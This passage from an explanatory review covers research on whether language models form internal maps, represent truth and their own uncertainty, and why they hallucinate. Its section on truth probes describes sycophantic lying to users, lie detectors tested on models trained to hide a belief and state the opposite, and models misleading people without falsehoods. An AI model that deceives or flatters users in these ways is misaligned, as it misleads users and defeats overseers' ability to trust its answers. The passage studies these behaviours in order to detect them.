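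In about a quarter of the illegal turns, a wrong but related intersection was the most active. In another quarter, the right intersection was still the most active, but the wrong ones together were strong enough to favour an illegal turn. Removing the noise in these cases eliminated 90% of the probability of an illegal turn. In 29% of the illegal turns, the true signal was so weak that the strongest competitor had almost nothing in common with it. Most of the rest came late in long rides, when a signal to give up and stop became active.

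The detours worked in a similar way. A single forced turn did not disrupt the network's tracking of the taxi's position, but repeated forcing pushed the taxi into long, improbable rides far from its destination, and 25.6% of those rides contained an illegal turn. The compression scores also reflected the map less than they seemed to. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. They could read the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, and the errors arose later, during the continuation.

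As a final check, the experimenters strengthened the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. They had to supply the true position themselves, so this locates the fault but isn't a practical fix. A good part of the compression failure remains unexplained.

Some of the disagreement between the teams comes from their definitions. Vafa and colleagues count a map as recovered only if the network accepts every legal route and no others, and the network still fails that test. Beckmann and colleagues look for an accurate map in the activations that influences the network's turns, and they find one. Their account also weakens the earlier comparison with random errors, which were spread evenly over correct routes. A network that loses track of its position late in long rides makes errors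 in clusters, and these may distort a reconstructed map much more.

### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A network can also have an accurate internal model that is too narrow for a new task. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

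Researchers trained a model on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then tested its *inductive bias*, which is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when many rules fit a few examples.

The simplest version of the test uses a marker that moves left and right along a line with five positions. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 labelled sequences of moves. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the network organises sequences by where the marker ends up, two sequences that end at the same position should get the same label. Before rescaling, the two scores are

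R = P(same label | same state)

D = 1 − P(same label | different states)

Both measures are needed, because a network that gave every sequence the same label would score perfectly on R. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, although its top predictions had always been legal moves.

For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The researchers also trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

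F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law of gravity. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simple method given the true state recovered the correct law every time.

One objection is that a planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could not have inferred the mass from the positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the additional training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

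Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network's input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated lists of numbers, so the network had to learn that they were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and the best linear estimate of the true coordinates from those numbers had an R² of 0.86. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

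Liu and colleagues gave their own transformer continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With the previous 100 positions as input, the network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the R² for force rose to about 0.999. The reason is visible in the standard approximation for motion over a short time step Δt,

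r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network needs the acceleration to predict the third. With 100 positions it can fit the curve, and its long-range predictions are then more accurate. Training for accurate predictions therefore gives it no reason to prefer Newton's method to Kepler's.

This reply shows that the original failure was not a general limit of transformers, but it covers an easier problem because the sun's gravity was equally strong in every simulated system, so the force depended only on position. Liu and colleagues also used probes but no interventions, and did not test whether their network would apply the force law to a new task.

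In a small experiment by Vafa and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also made mostly poor force predictions. Each prompt contained 450 positions and 10 true force values, with no indication that these values were forces. The models date from 2025, and AI has since improved greatly at physics.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without it. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

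This result does not contradict the orbit study, because the two test different abilities. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, and the researchers tested whether learning to predict them would lead it to a law that nobody had stated. GPT-6 Astra was trained on text that includes Newton's law and much of modern physics, and it could write and run programs. Chandra and colleagues infer from its results without web search that it had memorised large parts of the research literature. They graded only final answers, so the scores show that it can apply known physics very accurately, but not how it represents a physical system internally. They also note that their problems did not test the separate skills of choosing a good question and turning it into a calculation.

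### Pulleys, mazes and simulated rooms

In most studies of commercial language models, researchers can observe only the models' answers. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) used a task from research on human reasoning. They gave GPT-4, GPT-4 Vision, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus the source code for drawings of pulley systems and asked them to estimate each system's mechanical advantage, which is how many times it multiplies the pulling force. The correct answer was always a whole number from 1 to 5, so guessing within that range would be right 20% of the time. The models were right 23% to 26% of the time.

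The models' estimates rose with the number of pulleys and mostly ignored irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope. Robertson and Wolff infer that the models were counting pulleys, which often gives a close answer because systems with more pulleys tend to have a greater mechanical advantage. In a second experiment, the models could usually tell a working system from a jumble of the same parts, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.8. When the alternative was a connected system that transferred no force to the weight, the score fell to 0.46, about chance level. The models may have represented roughly where the parts were, but they did not reliably work out whether the connections transferred force to the weight.

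Those models are now far out of date. GPT-6 Astra scores 89.2% on the classical mechanics questions in *Physics* (2025), a university-level benchmark whose results now include recent models. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) finds that newer and larger open-weight models keep improving at mechanical engineering tasks. But solving textbook problems is different from tracing how a change spreads through a mechanism. *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) tested this kind of tracing with 18 mechanisms, and GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 76.1% on the simplest items to 38.0% on the most complex. None of these results shows how today's best models would do on the original pulleys.

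Mazes allow a more direct comparison, because the same maze can be described in several ways. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. They described the mazes in two formats, a list of connected squares and a grid of text characters showing walls and open squares. When told to reason step by step, Gemini solved 80% to 86% of the smaller mazes from the lists but only 16% to 34% from the grids. A model that built the same internal map from both formats and used it reliably should have done about equally well on each. However, the difference could come from misreading the grids before any planning began.

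The researchers also asked each model a question about distances, then two other questions, and then the first one again. The models mostly worked out the answer again from scratch. This is weaker evidence against an internal map, because a person with a map might also measure the same distance twice.

Newer models have overtaken these on small mazes. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of 100 mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 96, but only 15 when it could not reason at length before answering. The models typically copied the picture into a text grid and then searched for a path one step at a time, even when told not to. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of the mazes from pictures and 90% from a correct text grid, so it was much better at searching a maze than at reading one from an image. When a model writes out the grid, its accurate map is in its text, so we learn little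 from its success about whether its activations would contain a map if it had not written one.

Current models still fail to solve most harder mazes, although they are improving quickly. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 hard mazes in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 26% of a sample of 50, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 12%. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of 50 very hard Sudoku puzzles. It reached its output length limit on 14 of the 50, and an unfinished search does not show that the model misunderstood the puzzle.

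In another group of tests, models predict what an action will do. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used five text-based simulated environments, including household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). If someone opens a drawer, for example, the model must predict the description of what happens next. With three examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the real description exactly 77% of the time in ALFWorld and 73% in SciWorld, compared with 67% and 49% for GPT-5. Two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, reached about 99% in both after further training on recorded interactions.

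Exact matching marks a correct prediction as wrong if it is worded differently, so this difference may come partly from learning each environment's style. To check whether errors built up over many steps, the researchers had AI agents complete tasks in environments simulated by the trained Qwen2.5-7B, then replayed their actions in the real ones. In ALFWorld, a household environment, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment, so the simulation was accurate enough to plan in. It was much less dependable for WebShop, a shop with a wide range of products and searches, where the replayed actions succeeded only 67% as often.

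### What behaviour can reveal about an internal map

For the taxi networks, researchers have measured both behaviour and activations, so we can see how well one predicts the other. Beckmann and colleagues compared the three original networks with a smaller one that they also trained on random walks:

| Training routes | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where teleportation usually works | Long rides with no illegal turn | Success with detours |
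|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, original network | 99.6% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 88.5% | 96.7% | 77.5% |

The network trained on shortest routes was excellent at ordinary trips, yet its activations reliably distinguished only about one intersection in eight. It did represent the direction to its destination, which may be enough for most trips when combined with familiar patterns of turns. Success on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has an accurate map.

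The detour test separated the networks with poor maps from those with good ones, which ordinary trips had failed to do. But it could not show why the original random-walk network failed on more than a third of its trips. A network can fail because it lacks an accurate map or because it does not use its map reliably, and behaviour alone is often not enough to tell which. The smaller random-walk network coped better with detours because it lost track of its position less often, although its map was no more accurate overall.

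The taxi networks model a world with a few thousand places and fixed rules, and researchers can inspect every activation. With commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra, outside researchers can usually see only the answers. They can still learn a good deal by describing the same facts in different ways, or by choosing cases where a shortcut and an accurate internal model would give different answers. Consistent success on such tests makes a shortcut less likely. It is also direct evidence that the language model is reliable in similar cases, however it produces its answers.

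## Does a language model keep track of which statements are true?

A language model may represent where Rome is and still have nothing in its activations that marks the sentence "Rome lies south of New York" as false. To mark it, the model would have to compare the sentence with what it represents about the two cities and store the result. To represent its own uncertainty, it would need another signal for how likely it is to answer a question about latitudes correctly. That signal could be accurate even in a model with only vague latitudes for the villages of Chad, if it indicated that the model's answers about those villages are mostly guesses. Finding a map inside a model therefore doesn't settle whether the model tracks truth or its own reliability.

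Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give a reason why training might lead a model to keep track of which statements are true. The text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be about how people once believed this, while the text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be about other planets. A network that distinguishes true sentences from false ones can therefore better predict what follows.

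### Probes trained on true and false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They ran the sentences through two language models, OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B, and trained a small network to classify each sentence as true or false from the model's activations. They tested the network each time on a topic it had not been trained on, and its accuracy averaged 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. When they gave OPT-6.7B a few labelled examples and had it label the next sentence itself, its accuracy was only about 54%.

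A model can also write a falsehood before its activations could mark the sentence as false. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it can't revise those words, and there are few true ways to finish the sentence. In March 2023, GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest dwarf planet.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the probing experiment on a larger model, LLaMA-30B, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes were right about scientific facts 81–83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60%. If the probes had detected truth, negating a sentence should have reversed their output. They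 had apparently learned something that correlates with truth only in sentences without negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that more data would fully solve the problem. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences they can label with confidence, and the true ones are usually also easy to verify and widely believed. A probe that detected common belief would score about as well as one that detected truth. Examples of popular misconceptions could separate those two, but no labelled example can separate truth from what the labellers believe.

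They reject the stochastic-parrot argument that language models lack beliefs, and regard whether models have them as an empirical question that needs better probes.

### Consistency instead of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a clear-cut question can't have both "Yes" and "No" as its correct answer. They run the model on a question such as "Are cats mammals?" once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". A probe turns the activations from the two runs into two probabilities, p⁺ that "Yes" is correct and p⁻ that "No" is correct. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this quantity, averaged over many questions:

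L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Neither term of the loss uses the correct answer. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. It is 0.25 if both are 0.5, and 0.0001 if they are 0.99 and 0.01.

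Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Beginning a prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions did not affect most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. At least in UnifiedQA, the wrong examples changed the answers without removing the information that CCS was using.

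However, some useless probes also get a low loss. Suppose a probe gives 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it. Its loss is again 0.0001, whatever the facts are. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and doing the same for "No". Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS, with this correction, to pairs of plain and negated sentences in LLaMA-30B, and the probes still separated the sentences by negation. In the last layer, they gave plain sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. Their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because researchers assign "true" and "false" to the probe's outputs in whichever way fits better.

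A perfect correction would still leave other candidates. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), removing the difference between the two versions leaves CCS with the next most prominent feature, which need not be knowledge. Logical consistency can't identify the right one. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can be just as consistent as a probe for "true".

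### Separating truth from what usually goes with it

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) answered part of the objection by choosing sentences whose truth doesn't match other properties a probe might detect instead, such as how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Across their negated sentences about cities, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63. Marks and Tegmark trained another probe to tell probable endings from improbable ones in non-factual text, and it did worse than chance at separating true from false sentences in sets like these. They infer that the activations carry information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

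They also trained probes on sentences together with their opposites, so that fewer features other than truth would fit both. In the two larger Llama-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, a probe trained only on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" was more than 95% accurate at judging whether a Spanish word has a given English meaning. That would be surprising if the probe had learned something specific to numbers.

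Their simplest probe takes the average activations for true sentences and subtracts the average for false ones:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

To test whether the model uses this direction, they gave it two sentences labelled TRUE or FALSE and a third to label. If it does, adding θ to the activations at the end of a false third sentence should make the model label it TRUE. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, when the model favours TRUE as strongly as it does for true sentences. For example, suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages 0.8 for true sentences and −0.6 for false ones. An edit that raises the average for false sentences to 0.59 covers 1.19 of the 1.4 between them, so it scores 0.85. In Llama-2-13B, a direction found with sentences about cities and tested on sentences about Spanish words scored 0.85 when added to false sentences and 0.97 when subtracted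 from true ones.

The direction for probable text also scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 for the Spanish sentences, so this intervention is weaker evidence about truth in particular than it looks. Marks and Tegmark also used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they accept that their results can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

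The failure on negated sentences depends partly on which layer researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". They measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true sentence above a random false one. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same form. On negated sentences, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked the false sentence higher in almost every pair, but those in the middle layers worked well.

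As with the colour of an Othello disc, we can write this as a product. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let q be +1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can't distinguish t from t × q, because q is always +1. The sentence "The city of Paris is not in Australia" has t = +1 and t × q = −1, so a probe that has learned the product classifies it as false. In the early layers, t × q is more prominent than t, as if the network had assessed "Paris is in Australia" but not yet applied the "not". Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models represent truth along two directions, one for t and one for t × q. Poulis and colleagues found that the two are about equally prominent at layer 12, which Bürger's team had analysed, and that the direction for t dominates in later layers.

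This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they probed the last few layers of LLaMA-30B. Their more flexible probe or the small share of negated sentences in their training data may have contributed.

### How far truth probes generalise

Truth probes work best when a model can check a sentence by recalling a fact. Poulis and colleagues also tested them on arithmetic and on claims about lists, such as that exactly two of the five cities listed are in Germany. For these, the directions that separate true from false statements appeared only in later layers, and probes generalised much less well once a statement took a few steps to check. Telling the model to assess whether each statement was correct also changed the directions, and could improve how well they transferred between factual tasks.

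In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared very different kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, including definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), logical inferences and facts about fiction, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's novels. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but they failed when the model gave in to a user. To test this, the researchers had the model answer science and mathematics questions on its own, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's preferred wrong answer as sycophantic lying, which ordinary truth probes detected with an AUROC of only about 0.55 (0.5 is chance).

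One probe trained on every kind of sentence did well on all of them, including the sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some general truth directions and some narrow ones, and that a probe trained on one kind of sentence may pick up a mixture of both. Pushing the activations along a general direction made answers slightly worse, while pushing along a narrow one increased the model's confidence in correct answers. So the general direction carries information about truth, but the model may not use it when answering.

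The sycophantic answers also may not have been lies. A model that gives weight to a mathematician's opinion might represent the mathematician's answer as more likely to be correct, in which case a truth probe would have no lie to detect.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters, which are much closer to current systems than Llama-2 is. When a prompt gave the model a reason to lie, all the detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also used 13 models that developers had trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did far worse on these models. Only a detector that used the model's written reasoning still worked well, with 82% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). Part of that success came from Cooney's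 method of verifying the hidden beliefs, which favoured beliefs that appear in the written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

The way researchers define a model's belief also limits what these tests can show. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) treats an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently across five samples while acting as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The test drops every question on which that answer is wrong. This is sensible for detecting lies, but it excludes cases where the model is sincerely mistaken, which matter most to someone who wants to know whether an answer is true.

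Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, a November 2026 paper, reviews findings that truth probes are also sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors, and treats it as an open question whether models represent truth along one direction or several.

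### Predicting its own mistakes

A model that keeps poor track of which statements are true could still represent which questions it is likely to get wrong. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, the team showed the model an answer it had written, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability it gave to "True", which they called P(True). In another, they added an extra output to the network and trained it to predict P(IK), short for "I know", from the question alone. If the model gets a question right in seven out of ten samples, its P(IK) should be 0.7.

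Such probabilities have good *calibration* if, for example, answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. They have good *discrimination* if right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a probability of 60% has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its probabilities don't help find the errors.

The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if they could see all the options. P(True) also separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better when the model first saw several of its other attempts. Post-training damaged the calibration, but changing the temperature repaired most of the damage on several tests. After training on trivia questions, P(IK) transferred only partly to mathematics and programming. It could still help identify which questions the model would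 get right, but the probabilities were often far off.

To test whether P(IK) merely reflects how hard a question is for anyone, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the difference was small, so much of it may reflect general difficulty. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document that contained the answer.

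### Semantic entropy

Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, look for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are arbitrary because they change with the random choice of tokens. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the model sometimes names the mutation KRAS G12D instead of the correct one, KRAS G12C.

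They sample ten answers and use a language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In the simplest version, p_c is the share of answers in group c, and

SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Suppose six of the ten answers about sotorasib name G12C, three name G12D and one names G12V. Then

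SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30, and ten answers with the same meaning would give 0. Grouping the answers by meaning matters because ten different wordings of "Paris" would also give 2.30 if the software compared only the words. A service could warn the user, or decline to answer, whenever the entropy is above some limit.

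If all ten answers named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the entropy would also be 0. The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time, for example because it has learned a common misconception. Farquhar emphasised this in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), which described confident, systematic errors as the most dangerous kind. The software can also group answers incorrectly. In one of the team's examples, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly reported that the model was uncertain.

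Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79. P(True) and a probe trained on activations each scored about 0.69 or 0.70, and the probe did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset. This suggests that many of these models' errors were arbitrary. The ranking could be different for current systems, because the models tested came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

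Researchers calculate semantic entropy from a model's outputs, so it doesn't show that the network represents its own uncertainty. Better evidence for that comes from probes trained to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations. According to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), these probes generalise better than probes trained on true and false statements. This may be because the spread of a model's answers is a property of the model, whereas the truth of a sentence also depends on the world.

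### Familiar names and invented answers

Researchers have traced part of the mechanism behind one kind of uncertainty. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated its MLPs with 30 million *features*, units that are usually inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how features affected one another on a given prompt and tested the result by changing the original model's activations. For example, when the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

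They found that a group of features for declining to answer is active by default. When the prompt contains a name the model recognises, "known entity" features suppress this default, and the model answers. The default stays active if the name is unfamiliar, and the model replies that it doesn't know.

Recognising a name is only a crude sign that the model knows the fact the user wants. Someone might ask for the title of an economist's doctoral thesis. If the economist appears in hundreds of news articles, the name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even if none of those articles mentioned the thesis. The model still has to produce probable tokens, so it invents a plausible title. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that many hallucinations (plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact) arise this way. They found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts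 they tried, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism operates in some contexts, without estimating how common it is.

A separate study by Ferrando and colleagues (2024), *Do I Know This Entity?*, supports the basic mechanism. They found directions in the activations that indicate whether a model recognises a person or a film. Changing the activations along these directions made the model refuse questions about well-known names, or invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They found the directions in a model before post-training, and the same directions controlled refusals in the finished chat model. This suggests that pretraining produced a signal for familiar names and that post-training connected it to the decision to answer.

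## Why do language models state falsehoods, and how often?

A model that recognises an economist's name but never learned the title of the economist's thesis may invent one. This explains how a network can come to guess, but not why training would produce a network that guesses instead of saying "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation. It appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of its four authors work or used to work at OpenAI.

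In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek said "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The expected answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. Kalai and colleagues trace such made-up answers to two causes. Pretraining leads a model to state some falsehoods even if its training data contain none, and developers then choose between models using tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

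### Writing and judging

A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can double as a judge of statements. We call a statement valid if its probability is above some threshold, and an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues test this judge on a mixture that is half valid statements, drawn in the same proportions as the training data, and half errors, picked at random. "I don't know" counts as valid. If there are V valid statements and E errors, and the threshold is 1/E, they prove that

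error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here δ measures one kind of miscalibration, explained below. The ratio V/E is usually small because there are many more ways to get a birthday wrong than right.

The factor of 2 comes from the two mistakes a judge can make. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E, but the statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to the judge's error rate. If the judge rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model still gives the right total probability to the statements below the threshold, so the missing probability must go to other statements in that group, nearly all of which are errors.

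Suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone who never appears in its training data. One date is right and the other 364 are wrong. Nothing in the training data favors any of them, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and is wrong on the half of the test where the date is right. With δ at zero, the inequality gives an error rate in writing of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

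Telling correct text from errors is harder in some subjects than in others. A good model rarely misspells anything because spelling follows patterns, from which it can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings". Birthdays have no such pattern, so a model can learn someone's birthday only if it appears in the training data.

A third case is a pattern that the model's design makes hard to learn. Language models can miscount the letters in a word because they receive tokens rather than individual letters. Kalai and colleagues also give an example from the 1980s and 1990s, when common language models predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", and both sentences are equally common, the model will be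 wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors to expect. Let s be the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they say, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full version, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

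error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the guaranteed error rate is about 19%.

Facts seen only once matter, even though a model could memorise them, because they let us estimate how much the model has not seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose we read 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who come up only once. The chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is then about 20%. A model with a perfect memory would correctly state every birthday it had read and would have to guess the others. In their proofs, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that does this, and its error rate is almost at the lower limit. Under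 their assumptions, the limit therefore can't be raised much, although other calibrated models can make far more errors.

The estimate fits the familiar observation that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear often in the training data. The same is true of Rome's latitude, while the latitude of a village in Chad may appear once or never. Kalai and colleagues also say that a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns "largely corroborates" the predicted relationship.

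Counting the facts that appear only once in the training data doesn't explain invented books and articles well, though these have been among the most prominent hallucinations. Authors publicise their work, so few titles should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles less reliably than a database would, which is plausible.

### Why hallucination is avoidable

The inequality limits only models with a small δ. For the statements to which a model gives a probability above the threshold, δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and their total frequency in the distribution the training data came from. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave those statements too much probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training would not yet have reached its optimum.

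A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. But if people in its training data usually answer a birthday question with a date, the model gives "I don't know" far too much probability as a prediction of text. Its δ is then close to 1, and the inequality no longer requires any errors. Post-training can move a model toward answering this way, which is why Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as avoidable. Because δ measures calibration to how often texts occur, a model can lose this calibration and still estimate well which of its own answers are right.

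The theory also assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask about things as often as the training data mention them. Kalai and colleagues accept that these assumptions are unrealistic and expect more errors where they fail. More importantly, the result describes models straight after pretraining, so we can't use it to work out how many falsehoods an assistant still states after developers have trained it further.

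### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench might give an unhelpful "I don't know" only 3 or 4 points out of 10, while giving a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

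Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

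Exams have long dealt with guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, a guess has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

and abstaining scores 0. Guessing pays only if p is greater than

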